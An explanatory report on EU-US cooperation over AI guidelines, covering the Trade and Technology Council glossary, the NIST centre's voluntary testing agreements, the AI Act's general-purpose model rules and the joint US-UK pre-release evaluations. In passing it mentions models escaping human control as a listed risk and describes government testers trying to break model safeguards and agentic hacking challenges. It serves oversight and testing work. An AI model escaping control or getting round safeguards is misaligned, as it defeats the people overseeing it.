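# EU and US cooperation on AI guidelines, and the role of NIST's AI Safety Institute

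## The institutions and their powers

The European Union and the United States have tried since 2021 to bring their guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) closer together. Their first channel was the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC), where American cabinet members met European commissioners. In 2024, the European AI Office and the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, began more specialised contact. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws and enforces them in some fields.

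The EU has a binding AI law that applies to American companies, while the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, President Donald Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Cooperation therefore depends heavily on whether each body can require developers to act or only ask them to.

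### Guidelines, technical standards and laws

A guideline is published advice that nobody has a legal duty to follow. The best-known American guideline on AI is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023.

A technical standard is a specification that the members of a standards body have agreed on. Most members are companies, but some are officials and academics. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should run its AI work, including who is responsible for it and what records they keep. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. Adoption is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to the standard, as EU law routinely does. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a "harmonised standard", and a company that follows it is legally presumed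 to comply with the corresponding law. For AI, the AI Office coordinates this work with those bodies, as OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) notes.

The EU's AI Act is a law, so it binds companies whether or not they have agreed to it. It has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. A company that breaks it can be fined or lose the right to sell its product in the EU.

A text can move from one category to another. Texas passed an AI law in 2025 that offers companies a defence in court if they substantially follow NIST's risk framework for generative AI, which gives a federal agency's advice legal weight in that state. NIST also tries to turn its own work into standards. In a March 2026 presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described a pilot project of "zero drafts", in which its staff write an early text, for example on testing AI systems, collect comments, and then give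 it to a standards body as a starting point. Whoever supplies the first draft has a good chance of shaping the final text, which may later appear in another government's law. This is one reason two governments might care about the wording of non-binding documents.

### NIST and its risk framework

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its main work is still measurement. It keeps the national reference standards of measurement, develops methods for measuring against them, and checks that the standards are compatible with those of other countries. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) describes NIST's mission as promoting "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness".

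NIST is not a regulator. It does not license AI models or inspect developers, and it cannot fine anyone. Some of its documents, notably its cryptography standards, bind federal agencies, but only because other laws make them compulsory for government systems. Companies have tended to follow NIST's advice anyway, partly because the agency has technical expertise and no power to punish them.

Congress directed NIST to develop the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST wrote the framework for any organisation that designs, builds, buys or uses AI, and arranged it around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

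Governing is part of all the other functions. The bank decides who is responsible for the model, writes down how much risk it is willing to take, trains the staff involved and sets requirements for outside suppliers. In mapping, the bank works out what the model is for, whose applications it will assess, what data it was trained on and how it could go wrong. The bank may then conclude that it should not use a model for the job at all.

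If the bank goes ahead, it measures the risks it has mapped. It chooses tests, such as error rates for different groups of applicants, runs them before launch and repeats them once the model is in use. It also records the risks it has no good way to measure. To manage the risks, the bank uses the results to rank them and decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It then monitors the model in operation and keeps a way to switch it off.

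Organisations may choose to accept a risk because the AI RMF sets no limit on it. NIST left the tolerable level to each organisation and the laws that already apply to it, so two banks could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same model. This flexibility makes the AI RMF easy to use across industries and borders. It also means that no organisation can fail it, so a company's statement that it follows the AI RMF is some evidence about its procedures but little evidence about the safety of its products. In March 2026, NIST listed a revised version among its upcoming work.

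### The NIST centre

The Commerce Department founded a separate body inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced AI models and write guidance on how to test them. It has had three names:

- US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), November 2023 to June 2025
- Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 2025 to autumn 2026
- Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), since autumn 2026

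"The NIST centre" refers to the body under all three of its names. Its current documents use "SI" where older ones used "AI", after a September 2026 presidential order described in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. The centre is the main point of contact in the US government for companies that want their commercial models tested. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses the models of foreign adversaries and helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards. Its task of representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation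 of American technologies by foreign governments" bears directly on relations with Europe.

The centre turns to other parts of the government for expertise it lacks. It chairs a task force on national security testing. NIST's March 2026 list of members included the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. A model's knowledge of pathogens or nuclear materials is hard to judge without specialists in those fields, and few of them work at a measurement agency.

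None of this gives the centre a right to see a model, so it needs the agreement of developers, who commit no offence by refusing. In March 2026 it had memoranda with three developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). The memoranda gave the centre access to models before and after release, and waived the usual terms of service so that its staff could try to break a model's safeguards without breaching a contract.

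The centre's own legal basis is also weak. The Commerce Department created it by its own decision, and according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its second name in June 2025. Congress has funded it but, by mid-2026, had not passed a law defining what it is or does. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but a committee vote is an early step in passing a US law. Without a statute, the executive branch can rename the centre and change its tasks as it sees fit.

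### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Most of the AI Act regulates AI according to its use. It bans some practices and places heavier duties on systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring. That approach fits poorly with a model that can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, because such a model has no single use to regulate. EU lawmakers therefore added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The rules cover any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Most leading developers are American, so American companies have to do much of the work of complying with the law.

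Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model is in the Act's highest class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

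The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10<sup>25</sup> is a one followed by 25 zeros. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nearly four times the threshold. The model falls under the presumption even though anyone can download and run it.

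A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will reach it. The provider may argue that its model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. These adjustments are necessary because computation is only a proxy for danger. It is a useful one because a company can calculate it before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model. But better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models that lawmakers would have wanted to cover.

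Providers of models in this class must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and the computers that hold them from theft and intrusion. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the systemic risks include cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, models that escape human control, harm to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Developers can show compliance by signing and following a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

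The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to providers, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them to comply. Christoph (2026) describes its powers as a ladder in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Under Article 91 of the Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information, such as a provider's test reports or technical documentation. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the office, issues a warning. For an evaluation, it may appoint outside specialists and require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 also allows it to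 require a provider to meet a duty it has neglected, add safeguards, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market.

Before it uses Article 92 or Article 93, the AI Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct. Much enforcement may happen this way, without a formal finding that anyone broke the law.

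Under Article 101, the Commission can enforce all these powers with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He says the maximum is 1% for companies that withhold documents or access, but Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for them. The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas Europe's data protection law depends on national authorities in 27 countries, whose uneven resources have slowed its enforcement.

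Under the Act, a company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a general-purpose model, and the office has no routine right to test the model in advance. Voluntary agreements can therefore give the NIST centre access to a new model earlier than the Act gives it to the AI Office.

Staffing limits what the AI Office can do with its powers. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office had 145 employees in July 2026. Of these, 34 worked in the unit for regulation and compliance and 38 in the unit for AI safety. The rest of the office works on areas such as research, innovation and AI in health care. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, and argued that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.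 The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives similar figures, with 71 people in the two units and about 40 posts to be added during 2027.

### The three bodies compared

Britain left the EU in 2020, but its AI testing body is the one usually compared with the American institute. The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it describes its work as testing leading systems before their release, informing the British and allied governments about risks, and funding research into solutions.

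Like the NIST centre, it does this with the consent of developers, who can withhold it. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave UK AISI no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

The US has most of the leading AI companies, but its testing body, the NIST centre, is much smaller than UK AISI. Estimates of the gap differ. ABC News puts the centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff.

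| | NIST centre | AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision; no statute of its own as of June 2026 | Commission decision of January 2024; powers from the AI Act | Part of a government department |
| Power to compel | None | Can demand documents, model access and corrective measures; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |
| Access to models | By agreement, before and after release | By legal demand under Article 92; no routine test before release | By agreement, often before release |
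| Latest staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's (Transformer); 34 more AI posts at NIST requested for 2027 (House Science Committee) | 145, of whom 72 work in the compliance and safety units (Soares) | More than three times the NIST centre's (Transformer) |
| Latest budget | $10 million a year (ABC News); $27 million requested for 2027 (House Science Committee) | Part of the Commission's budget | About six to eight times the NIST centre's (Transformer; ABC News) |

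Officials and journalists often call these bodies counterparts, which suits the NIST centre and UK AISI because they do similar work by similar means. The term fits the AI Office only partly because, unlike the other two, it is a regulator. The NIST centre's closest match in Brussels is probably the 38-person AI safety unit. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists developing "tools, methodologies and benchmarks" for evaluating models among the AI Office's tasks, and the NIST centre does the same kind of work. The two bodies also share an interest in several dangers, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They have much less to discuss on fundamental rights, which the AI Act covers but the centre's list of tasks does not include.

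The difference in status also affects what information the two bodies can share. Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information that the Commission obtains from companies, but allows the Commission to share it with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU under a confidentiality arrangement. The NIST centre is not a regulator, so it is doubtful that it qualifies. On the American side, developers give the centre access under agreements that keep the results confidential, and a company that volunteers a model for testing may not want the findings to reach an EU office that can fine it. The two bodies can share test methods fairly easily, but sharing the results of testing a particular company's model is much harder.

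## The 2022 Joint Roadmap and the shared AI glossary

The EU and the US made their first detailed plan for cooperation on AI in December 2022, when the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) adopted the Joint Roadmap. The plan covered shared terms, technical standards, tools for checking AI systems and ways to track risks. Its main published result is a glossary, which defined 65 terms in 2023 and 13 more in 2024. The council last met in April 2024 and is now inactive, and the plan has produced little on most of its longer-term aims.

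### How the council came to AI

The idea of the council came from Brussels. According to Brattberg's *Adaptation or Atrophy*, it grew out of proposals for closer relations with the incoming Biden administration. The EU and the US founded the council at a summit in June 2021.

The council first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021 and set up ten working groups, on subjects such as supply chains, export controls and investment screening. The technology standards group was mainly responsible for AI. In its joint statement, the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council (2021) opposed rights-violating "social scoring", in which a government rates people by their behaviour, and planned talks on how to measure qualities such as accuracy and bias. Each side also noted the other's main project. The Commission had proposed the AI Act five months earlier, and NIST was developing the AI RMF. Neither side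 promised to align its project with the other's. Cooperation would be "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of the two governments, so each could still write its own rules.

A draft from two weeks earlier committed the two sides to work on a common toolkit for measuring and evaluating biometric identification, including facial recognition, according to the Council of the European Union's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Officials dropped the toolkit from the final statement, possibly because EU lawmakers were then arguing over how far to ban facial recognition in public places.

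The two sides promised a joint roadmap on AI at their second meeting, in Paris-Saclay in May 2022. According to Science|Business' *EU and US edge closer together on AI* (2022), they had moved slightly closer to a common approach, but their domestic strategies for regulating AI remained "poles apart".

The Trade and Technology Council adopted the Roadmap at its third meeting, on 5 December 2022 at the University of Maryland. The Commission had first asked EU governments to endorse the text under a procedure for non-binding instruments (Council of the European Union, *Draft EU-US Joint Statement of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, 2022). The Roadmap is therefore a statement of intent, and neither side could take the other to court for ignoring it.

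### What the Roadmap promised

The EU and the US both described their approach to AI as "risk-based", meaning roughly that safeguards should depend on how much harm a system could do. Their main examples were the proposed AI Act and NIST's draft AI Risk Management Framework. In the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), they conceded that they might disagree about who should assess risks, about "possible legal responsibility for the establishment of a risk management system", and about "the appropriate balance between regulatory and voluntary measures".

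Those disagreements account for most of the differences between the two systems. The proposed AI Act would legally require a company selling software to screen job applicants to run a risk management system, while the AI RMF would make this voluntary. The two governments were already arguing about such duties. In *Towards Strengthening the Transatlantic Tech Diplomacy*, a paper from early 2023, Csernatoni cites an American warning that risk-management requirements for providers of general-purpose AI could prove "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". Officials left that argument out of the Roadmap and planned work that both sides could use whatever their laws required.

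The work had three parts, starting with shared terminology. Officials wanted compatible definitions of words such as "risk", "harm", "bias" and "robustness", so that people writing standards or policies in the EU and the US would mean the same thing by them.

In the second strand, on standards and tools, both governments planned to promote international standards, look for gaps in them and choose some to work on together, starting with trustworthiness, bias and risk management. European standards bodies can adopt an international standard as a harmonised standard, so American experts who help to write the international text may indirectly shape how companies comply with EU law. At an event for outside groups in the months before the May 2023 meeting, officials from the Commission and NIST said that each side would keep full autonomy and that the "TTC will not produce standards", according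 to the European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1*.

The roadmap's main promise on tools was a public online repository of metrics and methods for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy. A company could use it to look up an accepted way to measure whether its face-recognition software makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Listing a metric there would not bind regulators in the EU or the US.

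The third strand was monitoring and measuring risks. The two sides planned a tracker of existing and emerging risks, based on data about AI incidents and harms. They also planned "interoperable" tests, whose results both sides could use. The Roadmap notes that accuracy alone cannot show whether a system is acceptable, because that also depends on where it is used. A program that labels 95% of pictures correctly may be good enough for sorting holiday photos but too unreliable for spotting tumours.

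Each strand got its own expert group, and the Roadmap divides the work into short-term and long-term aims:

| Area | Short-term aims | Long-term aims |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Set up the three expert groups, with work plans and plans for consulting outsiders | Hold workshops, review progress and update the Roadmap if necessary |
| Terms | Map how EU, US and international documents use terms such as "risk" | Develop or revise a shared understanding of the terms |
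| Standards | Survey international standards and each side's part in writing them; choose some for cooperation | Cooperate in standards bodies on the chosen subjects |
| Tools | Agree on a selection process and on criteria for judging tools | Add metrics to the repository and maintain it |
| Risks | Decide how to track existing risks and how to test for emerging ones | Create benchmarks and forecast future risks |

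The plan has no deadlines or budget. Most of its short-term aims are preparatory, so officials could meet them by setting up groups and agreeing on methods, without producing anything a developer could use.

### How the experts made the glossary

The terminology group was the first to publish. On 31 May 2023, at the council's fourth meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, the two sides announced a list of 65 terms. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) records that they also decided to give special emphasis to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the day before the Roadmap's date.

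The experts chose terms by asking whether each was essential to understanding a risk-based approach and whether defining it would help the two sides cooperate. For each term, they looked for existing European and American definitions, compared them, and chose or wrote a final version. The first edition of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* shows the European, American, and final definitions side by side with their sources.

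The European sources include the draft AI Act, the EU's data protection law, a glossary by the Commission's research centre and a self-assessment checklist by an expert group that advised the Commission. The American sources include the AI RMF, other NIST publications, and work by think tanks, companies and the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress. Both sides also used international standards.

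The experts settled differences in several ways. For "profiling", the American column repeats the definition in EU data protection law. For "safety", the European column has AI researchers' definition, which concerns accidents in machine learning, but the experts preferred an international standard, under which a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment in defined conditions. Five of the six terms about measurement, including "test" and "evaluation", have no European entry, so the experts adopted the American security commission's wording.

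The experts also listed 41 "pending" terms, which they left undefined because lawmakers or other institutions were still working on them. "Artificial intelligence" itself was on the list, as were "provider", "importer", "distributor", "operator" and "conformity", which help determine who must do what under the AI Act. EU lawmakers were negotiating the Act at the time, and the experts did not want to interfere. As a result, the governance part of the glossary has only two terms, "auditability of an AI system" and "standard".

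NIST and the Commission asked outside experts for comments between 27 October and 24 November 2023 and received 34 contributions, according to the second edition of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. The working group discarded comments about pending terms, so outsiders could not press for definitions of them. The comments covered 41 of the 65 existing terms. The group took the lack of comments on the other 24 as evidence of an emerging consensus, but this evidence is weak, since a few dozen contributors may have had no interest in those terms.

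The second edition came out in April 2024 with 24 amended terms and 13 new ones, for a total of 78. The additions include "prompt", "data leakage" and "deep fake", according to Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024). Another is "confabulation", which refers to false but plausible answers from generative AI.

Four of the new terms had been pending in some form: "AI system", "training data", "deep fake" and the life cycle of an AI system. The experts used the final AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March, to define "training data" and "deep fake". For "AI system", they used the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. EU lawmakers had already followed that definition closely in the AI Act, so the two sides agree on what counts as AI more because of the OECD than because of the council.

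NIST did the American share of this work. The second edition names six experts, of whom three worked at NIST, one at the Commission, and two at European organisations outside government, the think tank CEPS and InTouchAI.EU.

### "Trustworthy AI" and "risk"

In the glossary's first edition, the experts defined "trustworthy AI" by putting the two sides' definitions one after the other, so neither side had to give anything up. The Commission's advisers had defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. NIST had listed more specific characteristics in the AI RMF. Under that list, a trustworthy system works reliably, does not endanger people, withstands attacks and failures, protects privacy and treats people fairly by managing harmful bias. People can also understand how it reaches its results, and someone is accountable for them. In 2024, the experts added a sentence about respect for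 human rights and democratic values.

The EU and the US could both apply the shared definition of trustworthy AI correctly and still disagree about whether a particular system qualifies. The definition requires a system to be lawful, but for software that screens job applicants, "lawful" means different things in Germany and in Ohio. The EU's AI Act classes such software as high-risk and sets requirements for its data, documentation and human oversight, while US federal law has no equivalent rules and relies mainly on older laws against discrimination. The definition also sets no threshold for fairness, so two auditors could disagree about how large a gap in error rates between men and women is acceptable.

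The two sides did not define "risk", although officials had named it among the key terms to define. The appendix to the Roadmap shows how differently they used the word. NIST defined risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be, good or bad. The draft AI Act was mainly about "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends on a system's purpose and on the severity and probability of possible harm. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications might follow NIST's method and conclude that its risk is low, but the AI Act classifies assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use regardless of the bank's own tolerance for risk.

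In 2023, the experts put "risk", "harm" and "incident" on the pending list for the glossary, which is meant for the two governments' risk-based approaches. Their reason for waiting had largely gone by April 2024, because the final AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. They took other definitions from the Act but still did not define "risk" in the second edition.

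### Whether a shared vocabulary lowers costs

In the first edition, the experts argued that more closely aligned terminology would "reduce compliance costs and administrative burdens". Business groups also wanted shared terms. *Priorities for the fourth ministerial meeting* (2023), a paper by AmCham EU, which lobbies for American companies in Europe, called on the EU and US to press the expert groups for them.

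The saving would come from using the same work twice. Suppose a developer tests whether an attacker can fool its image-recognition system by changing a few pixels. The glossary's term for this attack is "evasion". If customers, auditors and officials in the EU and the US understand the term the same way, the developer can write one test report instead of two. Shared definitions can also spread into other documents. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, cites the joint definition of "accountability" in its *Glossary of Terms*. At least one agency has therefore used the glossary, but this is not evidence that any company saved money. Neither edition of the glossary includes an estimate of the savings.

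Sceptics can reply that compliance costs come mainly from legal duties and only slightly from confusion over words. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, keep documentation, design in human oversight and have the system assessed before selling it. An American company that follows the AI RMF will have done some of this already, but it must still do the rest, even if it agrees with European regulators about every definition. If a dispute reaches court, the judges will apply the Act's definitions and have no duty to follow the glossary. The experts wrote that they did not aim at "complete harmonisation or total alignment between the two legal systems".

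Csernatoni takes a position between these views. She contrasts the binding EU law with the voluntary American framework but calls the Roadmap "a promising step" towards convergence. She asks for more concrete goals and coordinated action, and notes that the Roadmap is largely technical and does not prohibit worrying uses of AI, such as facial recognition in public spaces.

The glossary is most likely to reduce duplicated work where it defines engineering terms. A shared definition of "data poisoning" (tampering with the data a model learns from) can spare people some of this work under any law. A much larger reduction would require the EU and US to agree on who counts as a provider, what counts as high risk and which assessments each side will accept from the other. The glossary covers none of these, so any reduction is probably small.

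### What became of the other promises

The two sides kept the promises that required them to organise themselves and agree on words. They announced no results on most of the others:

| Promise | Result by the last meeting in April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Three expert groups | In place by May 2023 |
| Shared terms | Glossary with 65 terms, later 78 |
| Survey of each side's work on standards | Complete by May 2023, according to the joint statement |
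| Joint work on chosen AI standards | No specific standard announced |
| Shared repository of metrics | No launch announced |
| Risk tracker | Plan for a catalogue of risks in May 2023; no catalogue announced |
| Interoperable tests | No joint test announced |

*Key Takeaways from the TTC Ministerial in Sweden*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, was positive about the early progress and counted the glossary and the survey of standards work as tangible results. The survey was meant to help officials find AI standards for joint work, but the council had more success with standards for other technologies. Its 2024 statement mentions results on charging points for heavy vehicles, plastics recycling and 3D printing. Technical details such as the shape of a plug are easier to agree on than how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system.

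At the 2023 event for outside groups, officials already described the repository as a longer-term task. The OECD now runs a public catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, which meets some of the same need. A separate transatlantic version would have had to offer more, such as metrics that regulators on both sides had agreed to accept, but the Roadmap ruled out any such commitment.

In the Luleå statement, the EU and the US said the catalogue of risks would help them understand the challenges of generative AI. The experts may have drafted a catalogue or a test method and kept it within government. If so, it may have informed officials, but developers could not use it.

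### The end of the council

The council held its sixth and last ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. In its joint statement, the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council (2024) announced the new edition of the glossary and encouraged developers to apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. The AI Office and US AISI also agreed to begin a dialogue on subjects such as benchmarks and potential risks, which let specialists work on testing without waiting for ministers to meet.

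Ministers considered the Roadmap unfinished and expected the new dialogue to help carry it out. They also said it was essential to "minimize divergence as appropriate" between the two sides' emerging rules, which left each side free to decide how much divergence was acceptable.

The meeting came shortly before elections in the EU and the US, and Baccini reported in *The EU-US Trade and Technology Council bear fruit* that the council would now take a break. Some supporters hoped to improve it in the meantime. The business lobby AmCham EU wanted the council to continue with clearer objectives, simpler workstreams and more transparency, according to *The future of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), a position paper it published a week before the meeting. The think tank CEPA had warned at the start of the year that the two sides were "moving at different speeds on tech regulation".

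The council did not meet again. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and two months later Wójtowicz (2025), in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, expected the council to matter less. She counted the AI roadmap among its successes, which she judged to be limited. The council had no treaty behind it and depended on senior politicians wanting to meet, so an administration with other priorities could let it lapse without repealing anything.

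The European Commission now says the council operated between 2021 and 2024. In *Welcome to the Trade and Technology Council Community*, a notice to the businesses, researchers and campaigners who had used the council's online forum, the Commission said that the format was "no longer active" and that the online forum would close on 30 September 2026.

In the 2025 trade negotiations, the EU and US returned to some of the council's other subjects. That August, they announced a framework agreement in the White House's *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025). According to the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025), the agreement included cooperation on export controls and investment screening, both of which had been topics for the council's working groups.

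AI guidance did not get a similar successor. The trade deal did not mention digital regulation, according to CEPA's *How America First AI Holds an Open Hand to Europe*. The same article notes that the Trump administration's AI strategy directed the State and Commerce departments to promote AI standards and governance through the OECD, the G7 and United Nations bodies. European governments also take part in those organisations, but so do many others, and none of the organisations has a mandate to carry out the Roadmap.

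## Agreements with developers and testing before release

The NIST centre depends on developers to give it models to test. Since August 2024 it has announced agreements with five American companies, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It has also published tests of three models jointly with UK AISI, but the AI Office took part in none of them. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a second voluntary scheme, which security agencies lead and NIST only advises on.

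### The agreements of 2024

The US and UK governments agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing advanced AI. Their memorandum provided for shared research and at least one joint safety test, according to The Verge's *US and UK will work together to test AI models*. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, calling the safe development of AI "a shared global issue".

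The two governments still needed access to companies' models to test them. On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set out how the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks. US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

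Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute could not sue a company that stopped sending models. The memoranda also did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

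Because the agreements were voluntary, they could survive a change of government. NIST had presented them as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the centre's work with both companies continued.

### How the institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI published their first joint test on 19 November 2024. It covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. On 18 December they published a test of o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. Before each release, staff at both institutes had access to the model for a limited period and gave the developer their findings. Both models are now long out of date, but the reports remain unusually detailed public accounts of how the centre tests an American model before release.

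The Sonnet test covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against misuse. The o1 test left out safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and helped the other improve its methods and interpret its results. For o1, US AISI also had help from specialists at the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model.

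The institutes compared each new model with older ones because a score means little by itself. If a new model is no better at hacking than models people have used for months, its release probably adds little danger. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with the previous Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, meaning it took a series of actions with software tools. One American hacking test used 40 challenges from public competitions, in which contestants exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of text called a flag. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual machine and sent back the result in the next message. This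 continued until the model submitted the flag or generated 100 messages.

US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a reasonable way to measure danger, since an attacker can often see whether a break-in has worked and try again. It also produces higher scores than a single attempt would. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is:

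1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>

Under this rule, a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would solve the challenge about 65% of the time. In the test, o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once, and about 35% of its individual attempts succeeded.

The main scores come from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

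| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

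The upgraded Sonnet beat the best comparison model on four of these five measures, and o1 did so on one. Many of the gaps could be due to chance. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave it a score of 45% on the American challenges, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The best comparison model scored 35%, with a similar standard error, so a different choice of challenges might have closed the gap. The individual results were better evidence of o1's strength, because it solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography.

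The British apprentice-level score is based on even less evidence. Apprentice level means the skills of someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience, and only 13 challenges were at that level, so a gap of ten points is little more than one challenge. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% at this level in the November report and 46% in the December one, although both reports describe a set of 47 challenges in all. The institutes may have changed the software that connects a model to its tools. They warned that results depend on this software and that their error bars do not account for it. If one institute can get such different scores for the same model a month apart, two governments comparing their results need to know exactly how each ran the test.

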